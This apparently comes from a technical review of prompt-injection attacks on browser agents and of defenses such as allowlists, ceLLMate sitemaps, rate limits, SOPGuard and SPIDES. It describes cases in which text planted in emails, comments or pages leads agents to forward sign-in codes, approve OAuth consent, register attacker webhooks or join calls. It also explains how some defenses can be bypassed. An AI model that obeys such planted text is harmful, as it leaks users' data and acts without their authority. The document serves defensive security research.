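One permitted site can be enough for an attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize their latest emails. The agent has to read the mailbox, which contains sign-in codes as well as text from anyone who knows the user's address. If the agent is also allowed to act there, an attacker could email it instructions to forward a code to them, and it could do so without leaving the mail provider's website.

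Making the mailbox read-only would prevent the agent from sending the message. That works if the user only wants a summary, but not if they want the agent to answer the emails.

#### Many authors under one domain

A website's domain identifies who runs the site, but not who wrote its content. If a list of permitted domains includes a forum or a document service, the agent may read and act on any comment or document that strangers post there.

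Broad list entries make this worse. In the version of Browser Use that Mudryi and colleagues examined, an entry for a domain also covered all its subdomains. Chromium has a switch that sets whether its check on new origins works by site or by origin. Gmail, at `mail.google.com`, and Google Docs, at `docs.google.com`, are different origins but the same site, so a check by site would let an agent with access to a document also access the mailbox.

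Chrome's design keeps the agent from seeing frames from unrelated origins, but many pages also load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers. These scripts can write text directly into the page. The browser treats that text as the site's own, so Iqbal concludes that it would pass Chrome's frame check.

To see how common this is, Iqbal traced which scripts had created or changed each element on 1,270 real web pages. The browser's usual method missed 58.7 percent of the third-party elements. This figure measures authorship, not attacks, and most of the missed elements were presumably harmless. But the result suggests that hiding frames removes less outside content than one might expect.

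A browser could instead apply different rules to different parts of a page. *Prismata* (2026) describes a research system that separates the website developer's content from content by users and outside parties. A model given only the user's task decides which kinds of content the agent needs. To cancel a subscription, the agent doesn't need product reviews, so the system removes them. If the agent is making a purchase, it may need the reviews, so the system lets it read them but not click on anything in them.

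This reduces the agent's exposure but doesn't help much when the task is to summarize a comment thread, because the comments have to stay. It also requires judging accurately who wrote each part. According to Iqbal, Prismata has a language model infer authorship from cues in the page's code, and the inference could be wrong. Websites could themselves supply rules for agents, as they do in the research system ceLLMate, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that this burdens web developers and works only if the rules are correct.

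#### Sign-in providers

Many websites let people sign in with an account from another company. If the agent has to sign in this way, its list of allowed websites must include that company's site, which may also host the company's consent pages.

The URL of an OAuth consent page can include the client's identity and the scope it requests. The consent pages for a legitimate application and an attacker's application may therefore share a host name and differ only in the part of the URL after it. A domain allowlist must then permit both or neither. If it permits both, an attacker who has registered an application with the provider can use planted text to lead the agent to their own consent page.

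Distinguishing the two requires a rule based on the agent's action rather than the site it is on. For example, Anthropic says Claude asks before granting any authorization, even on a site the user has chosen to always allow.

### Fewer routes between sites

Despite these weaknesses, the case for restricting websites is strong, because the restriction limits what a misled agent can reach no matter what the attacker writes. In Hossen's tests, seven of ten consent attacks succeeded despite an instruction to the model. If the consent site had been off limits, none would have succeeded, because the agent couldn't have opened the page with the button.

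The benefit is easy to count. Suppose the agent can read *r* sites and can also act on *w* of them. The number of ways to read from one site and act on a different one is:

> *w* × (*r* − 1)

For an unrestricted agent with ten signed-in sites, *r* = *w* = 10, which gives the 90 routes counted earlier. If the agent is restricted to the three sites a task needs and may act on only one of them, two routes remain. If it may only read, there are none. Some routes are much more dangerous than others, and the formula leaves out attacks within a single site, such as the one on the mailbox. But a restriction removes most of the routes, and nobody has to work out which ones an attacker could use.

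Restrictions also reduce the amount of hostile text the agent reads, for example by keeping misleading advertisements from reaching the model.

### Blocked tasks and too many prompts

Restricting which websites an agent can use will sometimes prevent it from doing what the user wants. Many useful tasks involve several sites, and the user may not know in advance which ones. For example, someone who asks for the cheapest flight wants the agent to find airlines they hadn't thought of.

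The *SPIDES* (2026) benchmark contains 56 ordinary tasks on 28 imitation websites, and 22 of them require information to move from one origin to another. A browser that banned these flows would fail those 22 tasks, or 39 percent of the benchmark, even with no attacker present. The benchmark was meant to include such tasks, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often legitimate work crosses between sites in practice.

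Asking the user avoids blocking these tasks, but earlier research cited by Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that people don't reliably notice warnings or act on them. Frequent requests for permission also cause prompt fatigue, in which people start approving requests without considering them. Prompt fatigue is a risk here because nearly all the requests will be legitimate and an attacker needs only one approval. A user who has approved two hundred harmless requests has little reason to read the next one carefully.

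Confirmation prompts can still be useful. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that their own simple injections often failed because the agent asked for confirmation first. But unlike most users, they were expecting an attack. *SPIDES* also argues that requiring approval whenever data crosses between origins stops the agent from working on its own. People who use an agent to save time are unlikely to keep a setting that makes them supervise every step.

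Anthropic has reduced the number of prompts in its newer panel, where Claude now reviews each action for safety by default and asks the user only when necessary. Anthropic says it tested this check with outside security experts, but it still recommends manual approval for work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name.

This default makes the protection depend on a model's judgment again. The automated check also differs from Chrome's relevance check in its inputs, which, according to Anthropic, include the latest screenshot. The screenshot gives the check more information about what an action will do, such as the wording of a button. But it may also contain the attacker's text, so the same page could mislead both the agent and the check.

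## Restricting which actions an agent may take, and how many

An allow-list of actions specifies what an agent may do on each site, so it can permit reading a forum but not posting on it, or viewing a shopping cart but not paying for its contents. A list of permitted websites can't make these distinctions. To enforce an allow-list of actions, the software has to recognize each action before it happens. This is hard with a browser agent, because its request to delete an email reaches the software as a click on a certain point on the screen.

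### Why a click has no fixed meaning

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent click only at the coordinates (246, 1023). The rule is useless because the same click could open an email or delete it, depending on the website, the state of the page and the size of the screen.

Rules about the agent's commands can fail too. In an attack on OpenAI's Operator, text in a GitHub issue led the agent to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News, a discussion site, and send it to the attacker. Meng and colleagues tried to prevent this in Browser Use by blocking the command that opens Hacker News directly, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result. Checking every page load against a domain list would have stopped this, but it couldn't have distinguished harmless clicks from harmful ones on a permitted site.

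Some developers restrict clicks based on the text on the button. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose software blocks clicks on elements containing words such as "refund", "delete", "transfer" or "password" until the user confirms. It presents this as protection even when planted text has misled the model. The method works on any site without preparation, but it catches only elements whose text contains a listed word. The button in Hossen's consent experiment read "Approve access", which contains none of those four.

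*AC4A* (2026) describes a system that ties parts of a page to permissions. Before the agent sees the page, the system puts dark boxes over everything the agent lacks permission for. On a game site, an agent with read permission can see the game history, but the delete buttons stay covered until it also has write permission. This protects private data as well as blocking actions. However, someone has to map the elements of each page to permissions, and a redesign could break the map.

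### From web requests to named actions

ceLLMate, a system built by Meng and colleagues, checks the HTTP requests that an agent's clicks produce. An order or a deletion normally reaches the website as an HTTP request, whichever button the agent presses. The request has a method, usually GET to fetch something or POST to submit something, along with an address and often further details. Its meaning is much more stable than that of a click. For example, a POST to `gitlab.com/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key, a credential that can give its holder access to the user's code.

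ceLLMate interprets requests using an *agent sitemap*, a file that lists a website's security-relevant requests and names the action each one performs. The site's developers or a trusted third party write policies for these actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition.

When the user gives the agent a task, ceLLMate works as follows:

1. A language model identifies the websites that the task explicitly names.
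2. For each site, the model selects the smallest set of ready-made policies that would let the agent finish the task. It also fills in values such as a spending limit.
3. The user reviews the selection and can change it.
4. While the agent works, a Chrome extension intercepts its requests, looks up the action behind each one and blocks those that the policies don't allow.

The model that selects the policies receives the task and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so text planted in a page can't influence it. The policies then stay fixed unless the user changes them. They resemble an authority envelope in this respect, but the browser enforces them, so the receiving service doesn't have to check anything.

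### A small policy for a shop

Suppose a user asks an agent to view the cart at `shop.example` and check out if the total is $50 or less. This table simplifies Meng and colleagues' Amazon example and adds an entry for changing the delivery address.

| Request | Action in the sitemap | Policy for this task |
|---|---|---|
| GET `shop.example/cart` | View the cart | Allow |
| POST `shop.example/cart` | Change the cart | Not allowed |
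| POST `shop.example/checkout/place-order` | Place the order | Allow if the total is at most $50 |
| POST `shop.example/account/address` | Change the delivery address | Not allowed |

The agent presses the purchase button with a $42 kettle in the cart, and the browser prepares a POST request to `/checkout/place-order`. The extension classifies the request as placing an order, checks that the $42 total is within the limit, and lets the request through.

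A product review contains an instruction to send the kettle to a different address, and the agent fills in the address form and presses "Save". The extension recognizes the POST to `/account/address` and blocks it because no policy allows it. The order can still go ahead, with the kettle sent to the user.

To check the price of an Amazon order, ceLLMate copies the total from the checkout page while the page is open, because the order request doesn't include the total and the page is gone by the time the request is sent. ceLLMate also makes the agent wait for each action to take effect before starting the next one. Otherwise, the agent could change a quantity and check out before the total updated.

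Even with an accurate total, the agent could place two orders for $49 each. Policies in ceLLMate can therefore count requests and limit the agent to one checkout.

Zenity Labs' Amazon attack would be harder to block because Atlas asked Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order, and the browser would have sent only a chat message. The order would go through if the sitemap listed such messages as harmless questions, so whoever writes the sitemap has to know what the site's assistant can do.

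### What the tests covered

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's protection on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. They took two user tasks and 12 attacker goals from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. The user tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote it. The attacker goals included stealing access tokens, deleting projects, registering the attacker's SSH key and adding the attacker as a collaborator.

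WASP's own injections were too weak to test ceLLMate rigorously. In the researchers' trials, fewer than 17 percent succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7 percent against the other models. The researchers therefore wrote a script for each goal that carried out the attack directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the agent. ceLLMate selected the right policies for both tasks and blocked all 12 attacks.

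This result is less impressive than it sounds, because every attack required an action that the selected policies excluded, so a correctly programmed filter was bound to stop them. The test does show that the approach works on a real web application, and that an agent can be allowed to comment on an issue but not to add a collaborator. But the tasks and the accounts at risk were all on GitLab, so the study didn't test a chain that starts on one site and ends in an account on another.

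ceLLMate should stop many such chains anyway. In the Comet attack, the policies would probably cover only reading on Reddit. The extension would therefore block the agent's reply there as well as its visits to Perplexity and Gmail.

The study doesn't report how many ordinary tasks an agent can no longer complete when ceLLMate is running. Meng and colleagues considered existing benchmarks unsuitable for measuring completed tasks and attack success across many sites. They did measure delay on a sequence of 11 GitLab page visits, which took 13.9 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.9 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.0 seconds with 300 entries. Users would hardly notice this overhead of about 7 to 15 percent, because agents usually spend much longer waiting for the language model.

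### Who writes the sitemaps

Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that ceLLMate burdens web developers. Meng and colleagues reply that developers already maintain files similar to ceLLMate's sitemaps, such as the robots.txt file that guides search engines, and have good reason to protect their users. They compare the effort to documenting a programming interface. Outsiders could also help, as they do with the public filter lists that ad blockers use. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap, with 51 actions, by hand, but they think software could generate sitemaps for sites built with common frameworks.

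*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) notes that websites rarely publish agent sitemaps, which suggests that the incentives to do so have been too weak so far. Its system, COBRA, can use a sitemap generated by a third party, but the user must approve the sitemap and any later changes before they take effect. This removes the dependence on the website, but few users could judge whether a list of web requests is correct.

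Without a sitemap, COBRA restricts the agent by host name. In its tests, this blocked five cross-domain attacks, but it couldn't distinguish between operations on the same host. Sitemaps therefore help most on sites the task needs, such as a mailbox that the agent should read but not send from.

A sitemap also has to be updated when the website changes. If a shop adds a new way to pay and nobody updates the sitemap, ceLLMate protects against that action no better than an ordinary browser does. It also doesn't check WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

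### Choosing the wrong policy

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 tasks for shops, travel sites and software-hosting sites. They used 751 separate tasks to test whether models could identify the websites involved. The totals below combine their published results.

| Model | Correct websites | Correct policies | Correct policies and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 744 of 751 | 207 of 209 | 36 of 37 |
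| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 746 of 751 | 204 of 209 | 31 of 37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 736 of 751 | 201 of 209 | 32 of 37 |

The last column covers only tasks whose policies need a value, such as a price limit. Two of the models made noticeably more mistakes on these tasks, often by leaving a value out.

Granting an unnecessary permission is more dangerous than omitting a necessary one, because an attacker can use the extra permission. When a user asked to create a board on the shopping site Shein and rename it, a model permitted only the creation. The agent would have been unable to finish, but an attacker would have gained nothing. In another case, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart, which would have blocked the task and also allowed the agent to add items to the cart.

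Real requests are probably harder than the test tasks, which the researchers rewrote to name the websites and include realistic limits. Many people would just ask an agent to buy a coffee maker. ceLLMate grants no access for that request because it doesn't name a shop. This is safe, but it rules out tasks in which the user wants the agent to find the website.

The user's review should catch some mistakes, and one review per task causes less prompt fatigue than a prompt for every new site or action.

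### Permitted actions with an attacker's details

An agent with permission to comment on GitLab can still post whatever an attacker wants. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate can't prevent this kind of misuse and left such attacks out of the GitLab study. *SPIDES* makes the same criticism, that ceLLMate doesn't track whether untrusted content has influenced a permitted request.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the user asked the agent to look up private data on one site and write on another. A policy for those cross-site tasks would have had to permit both actions, so the data could still have leaked.

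Access grants have a similar problem. A policy that lets the agent register a webhook also lets it register one at an attacker's address, unless a condition specifies the allowed address.

Conditions work well for amounts, recipients and web addresses, but not for free text. Two of the attacks in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* produced requests that differed from what the user had authorized only in the meaning of some text, so no fixed rule about requests could have caught them.

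A blocked request can still reveal secret information to an attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of planted text that tells an agent to fetch a permitted newsletter if a secret number is 0, and the attacker's page otherwise. The allow-list blocks the attacker's page, but an attacker who can see whether a request was blocked learns whether the number is 0. Someone who plants text in a forum comment usually can't see this, so the leak is a minor concern in most browsing.

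### Least privilege in *Mind the Web*

Giving a program only the permissions it needs is an old security principle called least privilege. Shapira and colleagues recommend applying it to browser agents by limiting which websites the agent can visit and stopping it from opening local files, changing cookie settings or altering camera and microphone permissions. They didn't test this or any of their other proposed defenses.

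This covers the parts of the computer that ceLLMate doesn't. ceLLMate controls web requests and assumes the agent already can't open local files or change browser settings. But Shapira and colleagues' version has no equivalent of the sitemap, so it wouldn't distinguish between reading a forum and posting on it. A product would therefore need both kinds of restriction.

One of their attacks shows why device permissions matter. A comment on a travel website led Do Browser, an agent that runs as a browser extension, to join the attacker's Google Meet call with the camera and microphone on. The attack worked because the user had already given Google Meet access to both. If the agent's task were to summarize a travel page, restricting which websites it could visit would stop the attack. If the task required Google Meet, the browser would have to withhold the camera separately.

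Shapira and colleagues also recommend asking the user before sensitive actions. In their tests, OpenAI's Operator usually asked before posting a comment, but it posted the attacker's comment without asking when the user told it to handle a summary "end-to-end". Confirmation is less reliable when the agent's model decides whether to ask.

They also propose that agents identify themselves to websites, much as browsers do. Services could then require extra verification for what agents submit. They would also know when to apply Hossen's authority envelope gate, but agent developers, browser companies and websites would have to agree on a standard.

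### Limits on the number of actions

A policy can also limit how often the agent takes an action. Researchers have proposed several kinds of limit, which count different things.

Shapira and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent may run or how many actions it may take. This would stop loops, like the one in which planted text made the agent OpenOperator reload a page for several minutes until it crashed. They also suggest basing the limit on how much work the task should involve. If an agent that should be summarizing a page starts posting comments or opening unrelated sites, the software could interrupt it. Shapira and colleagues warn that strict limits could interfere with exploratory tasks.

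*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file called agents.txt in which a site states how much each type of agent may use it. For example, a personal agent may use 100,000 tokens (small units of text) per day, while a subscriber's agent has no limit. These limits help the site manage traffic, but a chain of actions across several sites may need only a few requests to each.

A limit can cap how many times an agent may take a sensitive action, such as ceLLMate's limit of one checkout. These limits can also come from the user's request, as when someone asks an agent to send at most three emails.

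**New domains.** None of these proposals limits a task to a fixed number of new domains, though interrupting visits to unrelated sites would have a similar effect. A fixed limit would be easy to enforce because the browser can always identify the domain it is opening.

The following table estimates how strict limits would affect three of the attacks. It assumes that the model follows the planted text, and that sending, posting and approving count as sensitive actions.

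| Limit per task | One-time code stolen through Comet | WhatsApp messages sent through Atlas | Consent grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 actions | Probably succeeds | May reach only some contacts | Succeeds |
| One sensitive action | Succeeds, since only the final reply counts | Reaches one contact | Succeeds |
| One new domain | Fails, since it needs Perplexity and Gmail | Fails if the attacker's site uses up the limit | Succeeds |
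| No new domains | Fails | Fails, but so may the newsletter signup | Fails |

These results depend on what the software counts. If one click can send a message to 200 people, the software should count recipients rather than clicks. Under a limit on the agent's own actions, the whole script in Zenity Labs' attack on Claude in Chrome would also have counted as one action.

### A test of learned limits

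*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of such limits. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity. Their system takes some rules from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum number of emails. It bases others on records of similar tasks, including which tools agents normally use, how many actions they take, how many of those actions change something, and how much text the model processes.

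The system reduced the attack success rate from 38.7 to 16.5 percent on DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks. On the other three, at most 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded with the system in place. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without the system on three of the benchmarks. On AgentDyn, completion fell from 68.3 to 63.3 percent, though with a wide margin of error.

Du and colleagues added the rules one group at a time to find out which ones helped. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on DTap's telecom tasks and on AgentDyn, which covers shopping, software projects and everyday errands.

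| Rules in force | DTap, telecom | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits on individual actions from the user's request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also totals from the user's request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also a list of tools normal for the task | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also learned limits on actions and text | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from checking what each action did, for example whether an email was going to the right person. Checking totals helped considerably on AgentDyn but only a little on the telecom tasks. The learned limits made no difference to attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn, they stopped most of the remaining attacks, but agents under attack completed 57.3 percent of the user's tasks instead of 63.6 percent. The learned limits may be more effective than these results suggest, because they were tested after other rules had already stopped most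 attacks.

The learned limits are also easy to exceed. When an action would exceed one, the system holds the action, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the limit by half. If the limit was four changes, the agent can make a fifth by proposing it again. The researchers set each limit so that about one in twenty ordinary tasks would exceed it, so a stricter version would stop more attacks but also interrupt legitimate work.

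The agents in this breakdown called software tools, so it doesn't show how much a limit would help against planted text that leads an agent from one website to another. There seems to be no published evaluation of rate limits against cross-site chains.

### Repetition and spread

A limit on the number of actions doesn't determine which ones the agent takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* illustrates this with an agent that may send one message per task. The agent reads the user's calendar, a password-reset code and then an email from an attacker. If the email asks for a meeting, the agent is supposed to reply with the calendar. Instead, planted text makes it send the reset code, and the limit blocks the legitimate reply. If the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email, it has already used its one message and can't send the code.

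Limits are more useful when an attack needs many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

Limiting the number of attempts helps most against attacks that rarely work. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, reducing the number of attempts from 100 to 5 cuts the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 63 to 5 percent. If an attack usually works, even a limit of one attempt leaves the attacker a high chance. Hossen's consent attacks, for example, succeeded 70 percent of the time despite the instruction to the model.

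The formula can exaggerate how much repetition helps an attacker because it treats attempts as independent, but a model that resists a planted note once may resist it every time. A per-task limit also doesn't control how many people's agents read the note, so a comment on a busy page still gets many attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to retries after a refusal. Hossen's gate withstood the agents' retries because it applied a fixed rule. If a model decided instead and wrongly approved 1 percent of requests, five independent tries would raise the chance of an approval to about 5 percent. Limiting retries would therefore be sensible for any check that relies on a model.

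Limits can also stop an attack from spreading. If each hijacked agent messages *k* contacts, and a fraction *q* of those messages hijacks another agent, each hijacked agent produces *kq* more on average. The attack tends to die out if *kq* is below 1. If *q* is 1 percent, an agent that messages 300 contacts produces three more hijacked agents on average, and the attack grows. With a limit of 20 messages, the average falls to 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even a fairly generous limit could contain an attack like the one on WhatsApp.

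Limiting the number of actions doesn't prevent a consent grant, which has to succeed only once. All of Hossen's undefended consent attacks succeeded within a limit of 12 steps, or 36 actions. That limit was a test setting, not a defense, but a much tighter one would have made little difference because the agent only had to follow a link and press a button. What the attacker's application does afterwards doesn't count toward the agent's limit. The only approval limit that would have stopped the attack is zero, which is the same as leaving approvals off the agent's list of allowed actions.

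## Tracking where data came from before an agent may act on it

An allow-list that lets an agent comment on Reddit can't distinguish a comment about a recipe from one that contains the user's sign-in code. To distinguish them, the browser has to track where the text came from. Information-flow control does this by labeling data with its source and permitted readers. The labels travel with the data, and the software blocks actions that would violate them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, attributes the idea to computer security work from the 1970s.

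Conventional software can carry a label whenever it copies or combines values. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that this is harder with a language model, because the model rewrites what it reads and labels can get lost. Treating everything the model derives from outside text as untrusted would be safer, but it could prevent much of the agent's useful work.

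### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues, who measured how often unprotected browsers leak data between sites, also built a defense called SOPGuard. It extends the same-origin policy to the agent and works as follows:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the content in a database along with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, the language model identifies which stored items it used. The new text inherits their origins.
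3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's origin.
4. If any of them differ, SOPGuard pauses and shows the user a pop-up that names the origins. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

*O*(*x*) is the set of origins attached to a text *x*, and *o*(*w*) is the origin of the page *w*. The agent may type *x* into *w* without asking only if *O*(*x*) contains no origin other than *o*(*w*).

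Suppose an agent with SOPGuard had followed the comment from Brave's Comet demonstration. The one-time code would have passed through these steps:

| Agent's step | Origins attached to the text | SOPGuard's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's email address on the account page | Perplexity | Stores the label |
| Types the address into the sign-in form on a variant of Perplexity's host name | Perplexity | Pauses, because the host names differ |
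| Reads the one-time code in the mailbox | Gmail | Stores the label |
| Types the address and the code into a reply | Perplexity and Gmail | Pauses, because the page belongs to Reddit |

The first pop-up would ask about moving data from one Perplexity address to another, which looks harmless, so many users would probably approve it. The second would ask about sending data from Gmail to Reddit, which is much more suspicious because someone who only wanted a summary has no reason to do that.

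SOPGuard could avoid relying on the model by attaching every origin the agent has visited to everything it writes. But then an agent that had read the user's email would trigger a pop-up whenever it filled in a form elsewhere. Wang and colleagues therefore let the model select the sources and measured how well it does so. They compared the correct set of origins *O* with the model's set *O*′ by dividing the number of origins in both sets by the number in either:

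> |*O* ∩ *O*′| / |*O* ∪ *O*′|

GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 had average scores of at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match, with data from two to ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins.

Some mistakes in attributing text to its sources are harmless. If a text draws on a bank page and an email but the model attributes it only to the email, SOPGuard still stops the agent from posting it on Reddit. A mistake is dangerous when the model attributes the text entirely to the page where the agent is about to write it.

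On Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to 0.00, with and without planted instructions. It made tasks take 2.07 to 5.79 percent longer and had no statistically detectable effect on how many the agent completed. Scanning pages for injected text worked less well, because all five detectors they tested missed many hostile pages or flagged many clean ones. WebSentinel, for example, missed at most 1 percent of the hostile pages but flagged 6 to 44 percent of the clean ones, depending on the website.

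The 0.00 violation rate applies to attacks that weren't designed with SOPGuard in mind. Wang and colleagues also tested planted text meant to mislead the model about its sources. Handwritten versions made almost no difference, but versions that another language model refined over many attempts raised the violation rate slightly.

### An approval click carries no foreign data

SOPGuard runs its check when the agent types into a page. In Hossen's consent experiment, the agent followed a link and pressed a button without typing anything. The form it submitted contained only what the consent page had put there. SOPGuard would therefore probably let the approval through without a warning.

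Extending the check to clicks wouldn't solve this, because no data moved from the page with the attacker's note to the consent page. The note only influenced the agent's decision to press the button, and comparing origins can't detect that influence.

The webhook attack is different because the agent has to type the attacker's address into the settings page. The address came from the setup guide, which has another origin, so SOPGuard would pause and ask the user. This may not help, because the user told the agent to follow the guide and may see nothing wrong with copying an address from it. If the user had put the address in the task, SOPGuard would not have asked, because the text wouldn't have come from a web page.

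### Is the origin the right boundary?

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users. They support each half of this claim with a test case that they ran five times with each of five language models.

SOPGuard's origin checks aren't sufficient, because a harmful flow can stay within one origin. In one test, a direct message on an imitation social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The message, the address and the profile all had the same origin, so SOPGuard didn't ask for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

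To show that it isn't necessary, they used a harmless flow between origins. The user asks the agent to check a discount on speakers by comparing a deal website with a shopping search engine, so the agent has to carry the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs and asked for 33 approvals in total.

The first case is a sound objection to relying on SOPGuard alone, though SOPGuard is meant only to enforce the same-origin policy, as its name suggests. That policy has never prevented a social network from showing a member's private data on a public page. Browsers could leave this to the site because a stranger's message couldn't operate the site's controls, but now it can do so through an agent that reads it.

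On the second point, the two groups agree more than their wording suggests. Wang and colleagues accept that many flows between sites are legitimate, which is why SOPGuard asks the user instead of blocking them. The groups disagree about whether crossing between origins is a good reason to ask. A pop-up about the name of a loudspeaker protects nothing and adds to prompt fatigue. But the browser already supplies origins to SOPGuard. To distinguish a public product name from a private recovery address, the browser would need information that web pages don't currently provide.

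### How SPIDES labels a page

SPIDES gets this information from the websites. The user keeps a list of trusted origins, whose operators they trust to label pages correctly. These operators give parts of each page two labels. An integrity label records whether the operator vouches for the content, and a reader label lists which origins may receive it. SPIDES treats all content from any other site as untrusted and public.

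A product page at a trusted shop might have these labels:

| Content | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the agent sees at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and price of a kettle | Trusted | Everyone | The text |
| Customer review | Untrusted | Everyone | A variable, such as `[var_1]` |
| Last digits of the saved card | Trusted | The user and the shop | A variable, such as `[var_2]` |

SPIDES also keeps a label for the agent's context, which is everything the main model has seen so far. The context starts out labeled as trusted and readable by everyone. SPIDES hides any content that would make the label stricter and puts a variable in its place.

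The agent can work with a variable in two ways. It can send it to an isolated model, which reads the hidden text but can't act, and whose answer comes back as another variable. The agent can also reveal the text to itself. The context then takes on the text's restrictions:

- If the text is untrusted, the context becomes untrusted.
- If *R* is the context's set of permitted readers and *S* is the text's, the context's new set is *R* ∩ *S*.

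For example, after the agent reveals the card digits, only the user and the shop may read its context. If it then reveals a bank balance that only the user and the bank may read, only the user may read the context. Revealing more text can tighten the label but never loosen it. Paraphrasing doesn't remove a restriction either, because SPIDES treats anything the main model writes as possibly drawing on everything it has seen.

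### Rules for clicks, navigation and typing

Before each action, SPIDES checks the labels of the context and of any data the action uses.

| Agent's action | When SPIDES allows it without asking |
|---|---|
| Read the current page | Always |
| Click, open an address or submit a form on a trusted site | Both the context and the data are trusted |
| Click, open an address or submit a form on any other site | Both are trusted, or the site is a permitted reader of everything involved |
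| Type text or select an option without submitting, on any site | Both are trusted, or the site is a permitted reader of everything involved |
| Run code in the page | Never |

If a click, navigation or typing action fails its test, SPIDES asks the user.

SPIDES applies the stricter rule to clicks on trusted sites because it assumes that the user has accounts only on those sites, which makes them the only places where a click could spend money or change who has access. The browser can't reliably tell whether the user is signed in, so SPIDES assumes that they are.

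The rule for typing allows private data to go to a new site if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. A user can therefore have the agent copy their address from one trusted site to another without a prompt, where SOPGuard would have interrupted. But SPIDES doesn't protect the user from the model's own errors, so the rules may allow an agent that misunderstands the task to send private data to the wrong site.

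In the attack on the social network, SPIDES would have let the agent type the recovery address into the profile, because the same origin may read both. But saving the profile requires a click on a trusted site, and SPIDES doesn't allow that click once the attacker's message has made the context untrusted. Together, this rule and hiding the message stopped all 25 attempts.

### The consent chain under SPIDES

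Hossen's support engineer has an account at the service where the agent approved access, so that service would be on the list of trusted origins. Suppose the readiness page with the attacker's note is too, and that its operator marks notes by other people as untrusted. The task should then go like this:

1. The agent sees the readiness page with a variable in place of the attacker's note.
2. It asks the isolated model for a summary, which comes back as another variable.
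3. It passes the summary to the user without reading it, so it has no reason to open the consent page.

If the agent revealed the note instead, its context would become untrusted. SPIDES would then ask the engineer before letting the agent open the consent page, and again before letting it click to approve. The attacker would need the engineer to agree both times.

Two weaknesses remain. The isolated model has read the note, so an attacker may control the summary the user receives. The summary could present the access review as a blocker and lead the engineer to approve it personally, as the agents' summaries did in most of Hossen's tests with the authority envelope gate.

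The other, more serious weakness is that SPIDES treats unlabeled content on a trusted site as trusted and public. If the operator forgot to label the notes, the agent would see the attacker's text, the context would stay trusted, and the approval would go through without a prompt.

It is less clear whether SPIDES would stop the webhook attack. The agent could have the isolated model extract the attacker's address, then type it into the settings form without seeing it. SPIDES would permit this because the address is public. The agent would then click the form's button, an action that requires a trusted context and trusted data. *SPIDES* says that untrusted data never supplies the details of such an action without approval, but it doesn't explain how the check on the click accounts for text already in the form.

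### UCM

Zverev also worked on an earlier defense, untrusted content masking (UCM), described in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). UCM hides untrusted parts of a page and lets an isolated model answer questions about them. The isolated model may reply only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so an attacker can't use its replies to pass sentences, such as instructions, to the main model.

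UCM stopped every attack in a strengthened version of the WASP benchmark. Agents using it completed about as many tasks on ten imitation websites as they did without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

UCM doesn't stop an attacker from falsifying the isolated model's answer. Suppose the agent is looking for the issue marked critical in a software project. Text in another issue could make the isolated model answer "yes" for that issue, and the agent would then act on the wrong one. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking about each candidate separately, since several "yes" answers would be a sign of tampering.

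### MicroNet and its worst-case attacker

To compare these defenses, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, the set of 28 imitation websites and 56 ordinary tasks mentioned earlier. They put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list and labeled the content themselves. MicroNet also includes 56 attacks. In half of them, the attacker tries to leak private data, and in the other half, to make the agent take an unauthorized action. Attackers place their text in user content, in third-party frames or on their own websites.

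The tests assume a worst-case attacker. In 50 of the attacks, the attacker plants an instruction. If it reaches the main model, the test software carries out the attacker's chosen actions, even if the model would have noticed the trick. The other six attacks plant false data that the agent needs for its task. For these, the test software uses the model's real responses, because the data's effect on the agent's decisions couldn't be predicted.

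With five current models, the defenses had these results:

- **SPIDES:** no attacks succeeded.
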